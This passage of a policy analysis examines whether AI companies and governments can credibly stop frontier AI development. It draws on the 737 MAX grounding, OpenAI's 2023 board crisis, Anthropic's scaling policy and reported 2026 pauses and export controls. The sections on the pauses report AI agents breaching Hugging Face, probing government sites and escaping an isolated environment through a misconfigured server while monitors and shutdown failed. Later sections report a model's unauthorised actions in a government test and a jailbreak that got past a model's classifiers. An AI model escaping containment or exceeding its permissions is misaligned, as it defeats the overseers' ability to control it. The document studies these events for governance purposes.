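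The order in which countries acted fits this explanation. Chinese airlines had more of these aircraft than American airlines did, so China gave up more flights, but it had no need to protect Boeing. However, it had other reasons to act quickly, including a trade dispute with the United States and an aircraft industry of its own.

The evidence about the crash was also changing. The FAA said it acted because new satellite data and wreckage from the site suggested that the two accidents were similar, and Canada gave much the same reason. The estimated danger and the cost of stopping both shifted within about two days, so the timing alone can't show which shift led the FAA to act.

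There is also little sign that Boeing, the developer in this case, was testing a threat. The FAA had not publicly threatened to ground the aircraft, and by 13 March Boeing was recommending that the whole fleet stop flying. The case does show that a regulator may ground an aircraft even when this costs its country's leading manufacturer billions. But the FAA did so after 346 people had died, so a developer can infer little about whether it would have acted on its December estimate alone.

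AI regulators in different countries could help one another in the same way if they oversee the same model. The first to restrict it would face most of the political backlash, and the others would find it easier to follow. But airlines that wanted to replace their grounded Boeing aircraft with Airbus ones had to wait years, whereas users of a restricted AI model could often switch to a competitor's within days. A government whose own company was the only one affected might therefore see foreign restrictions as a reason to protect it.

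## AI companies that promised to stop themselves

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, most of the loss fell on Boeing, the company it was overseeing. If an AI company promises to stop its own projects, the overseer is its board or leadership, and most of the loss from stopping falls on the company they run. Here the developer is the staff and managers who want the project to continue. They know the company's finances, so the overseer will find it hard to bluff about stopping.

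OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project had good values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger. But OpenAI would make that estimate itself, so if it wanted to carry on, it could avoid the trigger by putting the chance at 40 percent.

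### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company that did the research and sold the products. Three of the four directors who made the decision were outsiders without shares in the company, and the fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist. OpenAI had warned investors that its mission came before their profits, and that they would be wise to think of their money as a donation.

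The outside directors had no shares to lose, so a costly decision should have been easier for them than for most boards. ChatGPT stayed online and research continued after the dismissal, so it wasn't a stop in the usual sense. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. But the episode did test whether the board could use its strongest power against the wishes of the people it oversaw.

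Within three days, staff and investors had made the decision much harder to uphold. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. It also offered jobs to any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. Some investors considered suing. The directors approached Anthropic about a merger, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined.

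Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

In the model, the staff and Microsoft changed both the cost of stopping, c, and its effectiveness, e. Suppose the directors had expected dismissing Altman to cost them 30 and to prevent 80 percent of an expected harm of 50. They would then lose 40 by dismissing him and 50 by keeping him. The staff's letter might raise the cost to 90, since a company without staff can't pursue its mission. Microsoft's offer would lower the effectiveness, because the same people would do the same work at a company the nonprofit didn't control. If the effectiveness fell to 10 percent, the directors would lose 135 by standing firm. Backing down would be worse only if it did them more than 85 of damage in addition to the expected harm of 50.

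According to the *New York Times*, one director, Helen Toner, told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. A director who believed this had less reason to fear the letter. But Microsoft's offer would still have mattered, because the work would have continued even if OpenAI had collapsed.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left, and the directors could have found out only by risking the company. That December, Business Insider reported that many had not wanted to work for Microsoft. Their threat was still easy to believe, because they could get jobs there and each new signature made signing safer for the next person.

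WilmerHale found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without warning important stakeholders, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. The directors also gave staff very little evidence for their decision. People are less likely to resign over a decision if they can see why it is necessary, so a board can make stopping less disruptive by explaining the danger before it acts.

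OpenAI's board now has a safety committee that can halt a model's release. Its members may own no shares either, but they would face the same staff, and a much larger company would depend on their decision.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy set levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, cites Anthropic's description of the policy as a public promise to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until measures were in place to keep the risks acceptable.

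Version 3, of 24 February 2026, removed that language.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Stronger safeguards in future | Required, unless rivals fail to match them | Adopted if rivals do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by the most capable states' hackers | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
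| Plans for later models | Safeguards set up to two levels ahead | Safeguards set one level ahead, plus a list of non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if it could do so at similar cost.

The old pledge was weaker than it sounded. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. With several companies racing, that condition could easily have been met. But Anthropic would have had to invoke the exception openly, which would have been embarrassing and could have attracted regulators. Version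 3 lets it continue without invoking an exception.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, and they correspond fairly closely to the terms of the stopping formula.

**The danger was hard to measure.** Anthropic had expected to know clearly when a model crossed a threshold. But its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, which meant the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, though the results didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. An overseer that can't estimate the risk will have trouble deciding when to stop and convincing others that it should.

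**Rivals would continue.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but American policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one company pauses while others don't, less careful developers could take the lead, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. If so, a pause by Anthropic alone might increase the danger, and e would be negative. Suppose a pause raised the expected harm in the running example from 50 to 55. The company would lose 115 by pausing and 50 by continuing, and no level of danger would justify a pause. Anthropic's argument could be true, but every leading company can make it, and each has an interest in believing that it is the careful one.

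**The later safeguards might be impossible.** Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. But the research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A pledge to pause until such protection exists therefore commits a company to pausing indefinitely, which makes the cost of stopping, c, enormous.

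Williams and Freund add that the old rule itself gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Banks similarly delay recognising bad loans when the losses would reduce their capital enough for the supervisor to intervene.

They were unhappy with the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk; or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause.

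But a pledge can be useful even if the company would probably break it, just as an unreliable commitment device can still deter a developer. If a product team builds an expensive safeguard because leadership might otherwise hold back the launch, the company never has to choose whether to keep the pledge. Anthropic reports that the policy pushed staff to develop better filters for dangerous requests. It hopes that public goals will have the same effect, but missing a non-binding goal would only embarrass the company. It wouldn't delay a product the way missing a required safeguard could.

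Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. Some dispute the company's present account and think the original commitment was strong. Either way, they have less reason to believe its next promise. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more about their risks. They point out that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. It could also have made some promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys a very capable model.

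Version 3 of Anthropic's policy requires a vote in one situation. If the company decides to proceed partly because rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and an outside trust must approve the report that explains the decision. This makes them take responsibility for the risk, but the policy doesn't require either of them to refuse.

### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its work, but reports differ on when. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July, while other reports describe a two-week pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August.

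OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's announcement, largely resolves this, because it describes several overlapping stops:

- Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code and then reviewed each kind of work separately.
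- Over the following weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for release. This lasted two weeks. OpenAI gave no dates, but the pause was over by 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August.
- From 7 August it required stricter security for Astra, an upcoming model. Much of the work on Astra was still waiting on 18 August to move to more secure systems.
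- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also still on hold that day.

The July halt and the August announcement were therefore part of the same response to the breach. OpenAI explained that response publicly only after some of it had ended. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and safety research was among the first work to move to the new systems. The two-week pause gave OpenAI time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI made the largest run conditional on more evidence from smaller runs that the model behaved as intended, but did not say how much evidence would be enough.

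Astra took no part in the Hugging Face breach, so the restrictions on it had a different cause from the rest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "critical" level for models that can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

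This is the best evidence from these cases that a written trigger can work. OpenAI treated uncertainty as enough reason to slow down, although it could have carried on while calling for more tests. But OpenAI had also written the trigger and run the tests itself, and by 18 August it was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI reported that the response involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

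The monitoring also came with a rule for later incidents. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The rule favours stopping because nobody has to prove that the danger is real.

### Anthropic's pause

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's, because its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning on unreleased models and followed two incidents reported in late July. In one,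 Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic must have made its argument to Axios during, or just after, a pause of several weeks between late July and the end of August. The company may have meant that its new safeguards made any further pause unnecessary. But outsiders who relied on its statement would have concluded that it had kept training throughout.

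Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Both measures sound useful, but the public heard about the pause only afterwards, so no outsider could check whether Anthropic had met a restart condition set in advance.

### OpenAI's pause in September

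On 20 September an OpenAI research model, working on a search task in an environment that should have been isolated, found a badly configured server that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring noticed within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that both its network restrictions and automatic shutdown had failed.

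The August rule expected people to pause within 30 minutes if they couldn't rule out a real problem, but it was little use if the shutdown didn't work. Apparently, people were willing to stop but unable to. OpenAI's later *Control Room*, with its 35-second halt, addresses that kind of failure.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This pause was broader than the summer's two-week pause, which covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for release. Customers could still use the products already on sale.

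Condon describes the pause as coming hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. But OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Radar Digital gives its length as 11 days, ending on 1 October, which also puts the start on 20 September. (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the escape to 2 September, but that doesn't fit the 11 days.)

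OpenAI said it would resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards. During the pause, it told its AI agents to try to escape from the research systems, and they found previously unknown weaknesses. When training resumed, reinforcement learning on its most advanced models used a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet, and OpenAI made continuous security testing a condition for approving new runs.

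KSL reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. This shows how little an outsider can infer from a company's statement that it is confident, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, since every system has flaws.

| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
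|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face breach | Two incidents, one in a UK government test | Escape from an isolated environment |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning on latest models intended for release | Reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Several weeks | 11 days |
| What continued | Smaller runs and evaluations | Other training | Products already on sale |
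| When the public heard | After the two weeks | Afterwards | After about five days |

### Why the companies stopped

All three pauses followed evidence that the danger was greater than the companies had thought. Although the September escape did very little damage, OpenAI paused because it had learned that its isolation and its shutdown could fail at the same time, so a worse incident was more likely than it had believed. The pause also let OpenAI search for other weaknesses, as in the earlier example, where a short pause for testing was worthwhile because it showed how dangerous the project was.

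The companies also limited their losses by stopping research that customers couldn't see while continuing to sell their existing models. Nolan notes that both were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars and didn't want to slow down so much that customers moved to a rival. The planned share sales could also have made a pause more attractive, because investors might worry more about another break-in than about two lost weeks. If so, pausing hurt the companies less than the research delays suggest, and may have left them better off.

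The breaches were public, US lawmakers were calling for new controls, and METR was reviewing incidents at both companies, so both were under outside scrutiny. But a company that paused only for show would have announced it immediately, and neither did so in the summer. In September, OpenAI seems to have stopped several days before it told the public. That delay weakens the case that public pressure was the main cause, but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI may have expected the news to come out anyway.

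The most likely explanation is that the incidents made the companies think the danger was greater, at a time when a narrow pause required little sacrifice. Public attention probably affected what they disclosed more than whether they stopped. The evidence can't settle this, because a company may notice a danger, continue and never mention it. For the same reason, the known pauses can't show how often companies continue despite seeing a serious risk.

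Anthropic paused less than six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so the pledge wasn't necessary for a short pause. Even with the pledge, the company might not have paused for long.

The staff's position had also changed since 2023. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that year, employees put pressure on the board by threatening to leave. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. A leader who ordered a pause that summer would have had less reason to fear a walkout, and might have lost researchers by refusing to pause. Employees might withdraw this support if a pause threatened the value of their shares.

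### What short pauses reveal about long ones

The pauses show that the leaders of both companies can stop important training and are willing to lose several weeks of progress. Before 2026, many people doubted even that. A developer at either company now has reason to expect a pause after a serious security failure.

A company's promise to pause for six months is much less credible than a promise to pause for two weeks, because its weekly losses rise as customers move to a rival. Suppose it loses 1 unit in each of the first four weeks and 5 in every week after that. It would lose 2 units in a two-week pause and 114 in a 26-week pause. If the shorter pause prevents an expected harm of 3 units and the longer one prevents 40, the company will pause for two weeks whenever something goes wrong but never for six months.

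OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. Thirteen two-week pauses, which add up to the same six months, would cost the company in this example only 26 if customers stayed through each one. But repeated pauses only help with problems that engineers can fix in two weeks, such as a badly configured server. If a model had learned to hide its intentions, researchers might need months or years to find a reliable remedy, and OpenAI would face the choice that Anthropic wanted to avoid when it rewrote its policy.

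Competition didn't test these pauses much either. In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training within weeks of the other, perhaps without knowing about the other's pause, so neither lost much ground to its closest competitor. OpenAI seems to have paused alone in September, but only for 11 days. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Two companies are often closer together than the two countries in that model, so a lead could disappear sooner, but probably not in 11 days.

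A long pause would be more informative if the company continued it after a rival had released a better model, because it would show how much business the leadership was prepared to lose instead of how much research it was prepared to postpone. None of the pauses of 2026 lasted long enough for a rival's release to matter.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not only ad hoc decisions. Each company chose its own trigger, length and restart condition after something had gone wrong, so its rivals could not have planned on the pause or confirmed it.

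### "None of us can slow down alone"

Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown, and company heads argued that none of them could slow down alone. OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, and promised to work on shared standards with other companies whether or not governments helped. But President Trump told reporters that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

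The company heads may be sincere, but a company that planned to cheat would have reason to make the same statement. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows what one company gains, depending on the other's choice.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 or 14 | 4 |

In either version, the company can truthfully say that it won't slow down alone and that both companies would be better off if they slowed down together. If racing while the rival slows down is worth 8, perhaps because the company fears an accident, it prefers to slow down whenever it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will too. Reliable inspections might give it that confidence. If it is worth 14, the company always prefers to race, so inspections alone achieve nothing. A penalty of more than 4 for racing would then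 make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did.

A government that believed the companies' promises might therefore set up inspections without penalties and find that no company slowed down. If it imposed the penalty, the companies would slow down in both cases, provided that they expected the government to collect it.

A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did could support that claim by letting outsiders inspect its training before its rivals do. If it meant what it said, it would lose little beyond risking its trade secrets, whereas a company that hoped to race while its rivals waited would lose the chance to do so unnoticed. OpenAI and Anthropic took a small step in this direction when they invited METR to review their incidents, but rivals can't learn what either company is training now from a review of past incidents.

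## Governments that ordered or threatened to stop AI companies

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Unlike a company that pauses its own work, Anthropic could not choose when the restriction would start or end. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the ban was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

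### A jailbreak and a 90-minute deadline

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same system with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, available to the public from 9 June, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

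Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. They had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and the company had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic had cut off one such firm when the government asked.

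Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day. Officials spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they didn't describe. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the controls and warning of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

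The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the requirement also covered foreigners in America, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone worldwide.

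It is unclear whether Anthropic defied a threat that afternoon. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that officials had asked the company to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that it had refused. But the company had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. Officials also may not have mentioned export controls before the 90 minutes ran out. If they didn't, Anthropic knew that the government wanted the models withdrawn but not what would happen if it kept them available.

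The deadline also left Anthropic with little to gain by complying. Nobody could build and test a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so the only way to obey was to withdraw both models, which was also the penalty for disobeying. A voluntary withdrawal might have ended sooner and done less damage to the company's relationship with the government. But a threat works better when complying harms the developer much less than being stopped would, and here the harm was nearly the same either way.

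### What the stop cost each side

Anthropic lost its best products while preparing to sell shares to the public. Its most recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Its rivals' models stayed on sale, but Anthropic could still sell its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and many customers could switch to those older models.

The government lost less in the short term, mainly because it acted early. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few hospitals or agencies could have come to depend on it. The larger losses were abroad. The administration had a programme to promote American AI to allies, and Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes industry sources who feared that foreign customers would hesitate to buy models that Washington could switch off. Applications to the programme were due on 30 June, the day the controls ended. The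 timing may be a coincidence. Two weeks earlier, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) had suggested that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry.

Some of the harm fell directly on allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. A government weighs such losses only as far as it values its allies' security or expects them to respond. They might, for example, buy less American software in later years, when other officials will be in charge.

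The stop may have pleased some of the officials who could order it. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls. Economic damage is less of a deterrent to an official who enjoys hurting the company. The case therefore shows that this government would stop Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence that it would stop a company it liked.

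The penalty in the earlier dispute was also harder to sustain, because the administration had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, which deprived the government of its own tools. Anthropic went to court rather than give in. Meanwhile, its engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. A ban on government use is a weak threat if the government makes exceptions whenever it needs the product.

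It is also unclear how much harm the stop prevented, and the two sides disagreed more about what the jailbreak implied than about whether it existed. Anthropic tested the jailbreak afterwards and found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If the danger was only what Amazon had demonstrated, withdrawing Fable 5 achieved almost nothing, because an attacker could use another model. But officials may have feared that a better jailbreak would give users access to everything Mythos 5 could do. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No other public model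 was as capable, so a stop could have been quite effective against that danger.

### How the stop ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. By some accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which most experts think are impossible for any current model. Ten days later the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

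Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

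The government accepted safeguards that someone may eventually bypass, and gave up control over which foreigners could use Fable 5. Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the market returned to roughly where it had been before the order.

Anthropic conceded more on paper, but it said some of its commitments continued work it was already doing, and the government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The stop probably sped up work on the classifier and expanded joint testing. The government might have got much of this by asking in May, without upsetting its allies.

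Bargaining theory suggests that both sides' losses during the stop determined the deal, and both had reasons to hurry. It is unclear which side was more desperate, because the terms are vague and neither side published its initial demands. This also makes it hard for other developers to learn from the case. They know what Anthropic promised, but not which promise ended the stop or whether the government would have held out for another month.

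### OpenAI's delayed release

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government had asked for the limited release. The company objected to such requests becoming the long-term default, but agreed to this one because it thought complying was the quickest way to a wider release.

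The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the models, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking with the administration. The government may therefore have obtained safety improvements without issuing an order.

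OpenAI's decision to comply is the best evidence that the Fable directive made later requests more believable. OpenAI had just seen what happened to a rival that refused, and it complied, though it complained. But it might have agreed even if the government had never issued the Fable directive. It had agreed in 2024 to let the government test its models, and it was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. Waiting also put it at less of a disadvantage than usual, because its strongest competitor's best model was unavailable for the first five days.

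The government denied that it had stopped anything. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received approval, a White House official answered that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. A government that never gave an order can't lose a lawsuit over it or be accused of backing down. But other developers can't tell what they have to do, and a start-up without staff in Washington may not even know that it should ask.

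### Whether later threats became more believable

After June, a developer could no longer reasonably doubt that an administration so opposed to regulation would withdraw a leading American model. One person told Axios that the directive amounted to a licensing regime and that companies would no longer defy the White House. An official added that any model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration.

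A developer has no reason to meet a government's conditions, however severe the threat, unless it also believes that complying will protect it. Anthropic had told officials about its release in advance and still lost its model. If other developers conclude that Anthropic was really punished for quarrelling with the Pentagon, they will work on their relations with the White House rather than on their safeguards.

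The government has shown that it will bear an 18-day stop on a new model, but not that it would bear six months without a model that thousands of companies rely on. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) argues that the immediate crisis has passed but that the terms still need careful scrutiny. Lutnick's right to reimpose controls keeps some pressure on Anthropic, but a second interruption would look like a habit to foreign customers.

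On balance, the directive made short stops before or just after a release much more believable, and may have made long stops slightly more believable. It probably did little to persuade developers that meeting safety conditions would protect them. Chatham House calls the government's approach volatile. Volatility can frighten developers into caution, but only if they can tell which choices are cautious.

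### Cruise and Tesla in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has stronger legal powers over cars than the US federal government has over AI models, because companies need its permits to operate driverless cars and its licences to make and sell cars. Its two best-known cases ended very differently.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, after several collisions, Cruise halved its fleet there at the request of the California DMV. On 2 October another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a safety driver. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because DMV officials had not at first learned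 about the dragging.

The DMV gave up little by suspending Cruise. Few people depended on the taxis, and Cruise's rival Waymo kept running. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, although no other state had ordered it to. The California suspension was still in force when General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

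The Cruise case suggests that a regulator can keep a product suspended for a long time when few people miss it. It also shows that the formal penalty can be a small part of what a developer loses. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, and the company had to rebuild trust with regulators everywhere. But General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding the business when it gave up on Cruise, so the suspension may only have hastened the end.

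The Tesla case took much longer and did not stop the company from making or selling cars. In 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", since both systems need an attentive driver. In December 2025 an administrative judge recommended suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV accepted the finding but immediately stayed the manufacturing suspension, and it delayed the sales suspension for 60 days to give Tesla time to correct its marketing.

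Few people would have believed a threat to suspend Tesla's manufacturing licence over the name of a product, because the suspension could have idled its factory in Fremont, which employs about 20,000 people. A month without sales in California, Tesla's largest American market, would also have hurt the state through lost taxes and annoyed buyers, but far less. By staying the manufacturing suspension, the DMV kept a penalty it could plausibly use.

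Tesla said in December that its sales would continue without interruption. By February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the DMV announced that it would not suspend either licence. Tesla also sued to overturn the finding. The threat worked, but dropping a name costs a company much less than redesigning a product, so the case is poor evidence of what Tesla would have done if the DMV had demanded safer software.

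### National blocks of ChatGPT and Grok

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that the company had no clear legal basis for training on such data and did not check whether users were children. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing this data, so it blocked the service there. As in the Fable case, a narrow order led to a wider withdrawal. But OpenAI could limit the withdrawal to Italy because a company can roughly tell which country a user is in, even though it can't tell the user's nationality.

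In April the authority published its conditions, which included clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them for the service to return on 28 April, after about four weeks. Because the conditions were public, other companies could see what had ended the stop, which they could not do in June 2026.

The authority was independent and did not answer to ChatGPT's users, though Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, criticized it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block increased. These findings suggest that such a stop quickly becomes less disruptive, but also less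 effective, as people find substitutes.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, around the start of 2026. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines within the following week. They did not block X, the social network through which many people used Grok, which made the blocks easier to impose but also easier to get round. On 14 January xAI said it would prevent users from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia on 1 February, all after the company gave assurances.

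The outcome can't be attributed to the three blocks alone, because regulators in Europe, Britain and California were investigating at the same time. Britain could have asked a court to block X under its online safety law, but opened an investigation instead. A member of the US Congress threatened sanctions if Britain banned X. Retaliation by another country adds to the harm an overseer suffers from stopping a company, and it is most likely when the company is from a powerful ally.

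| Case | What stopped | Cost to the overseer | Developer's response | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Both models, worldwide | Confidence of allies and foreign buyers | Complied, then added a safeguard and promised more testing | 18 days |
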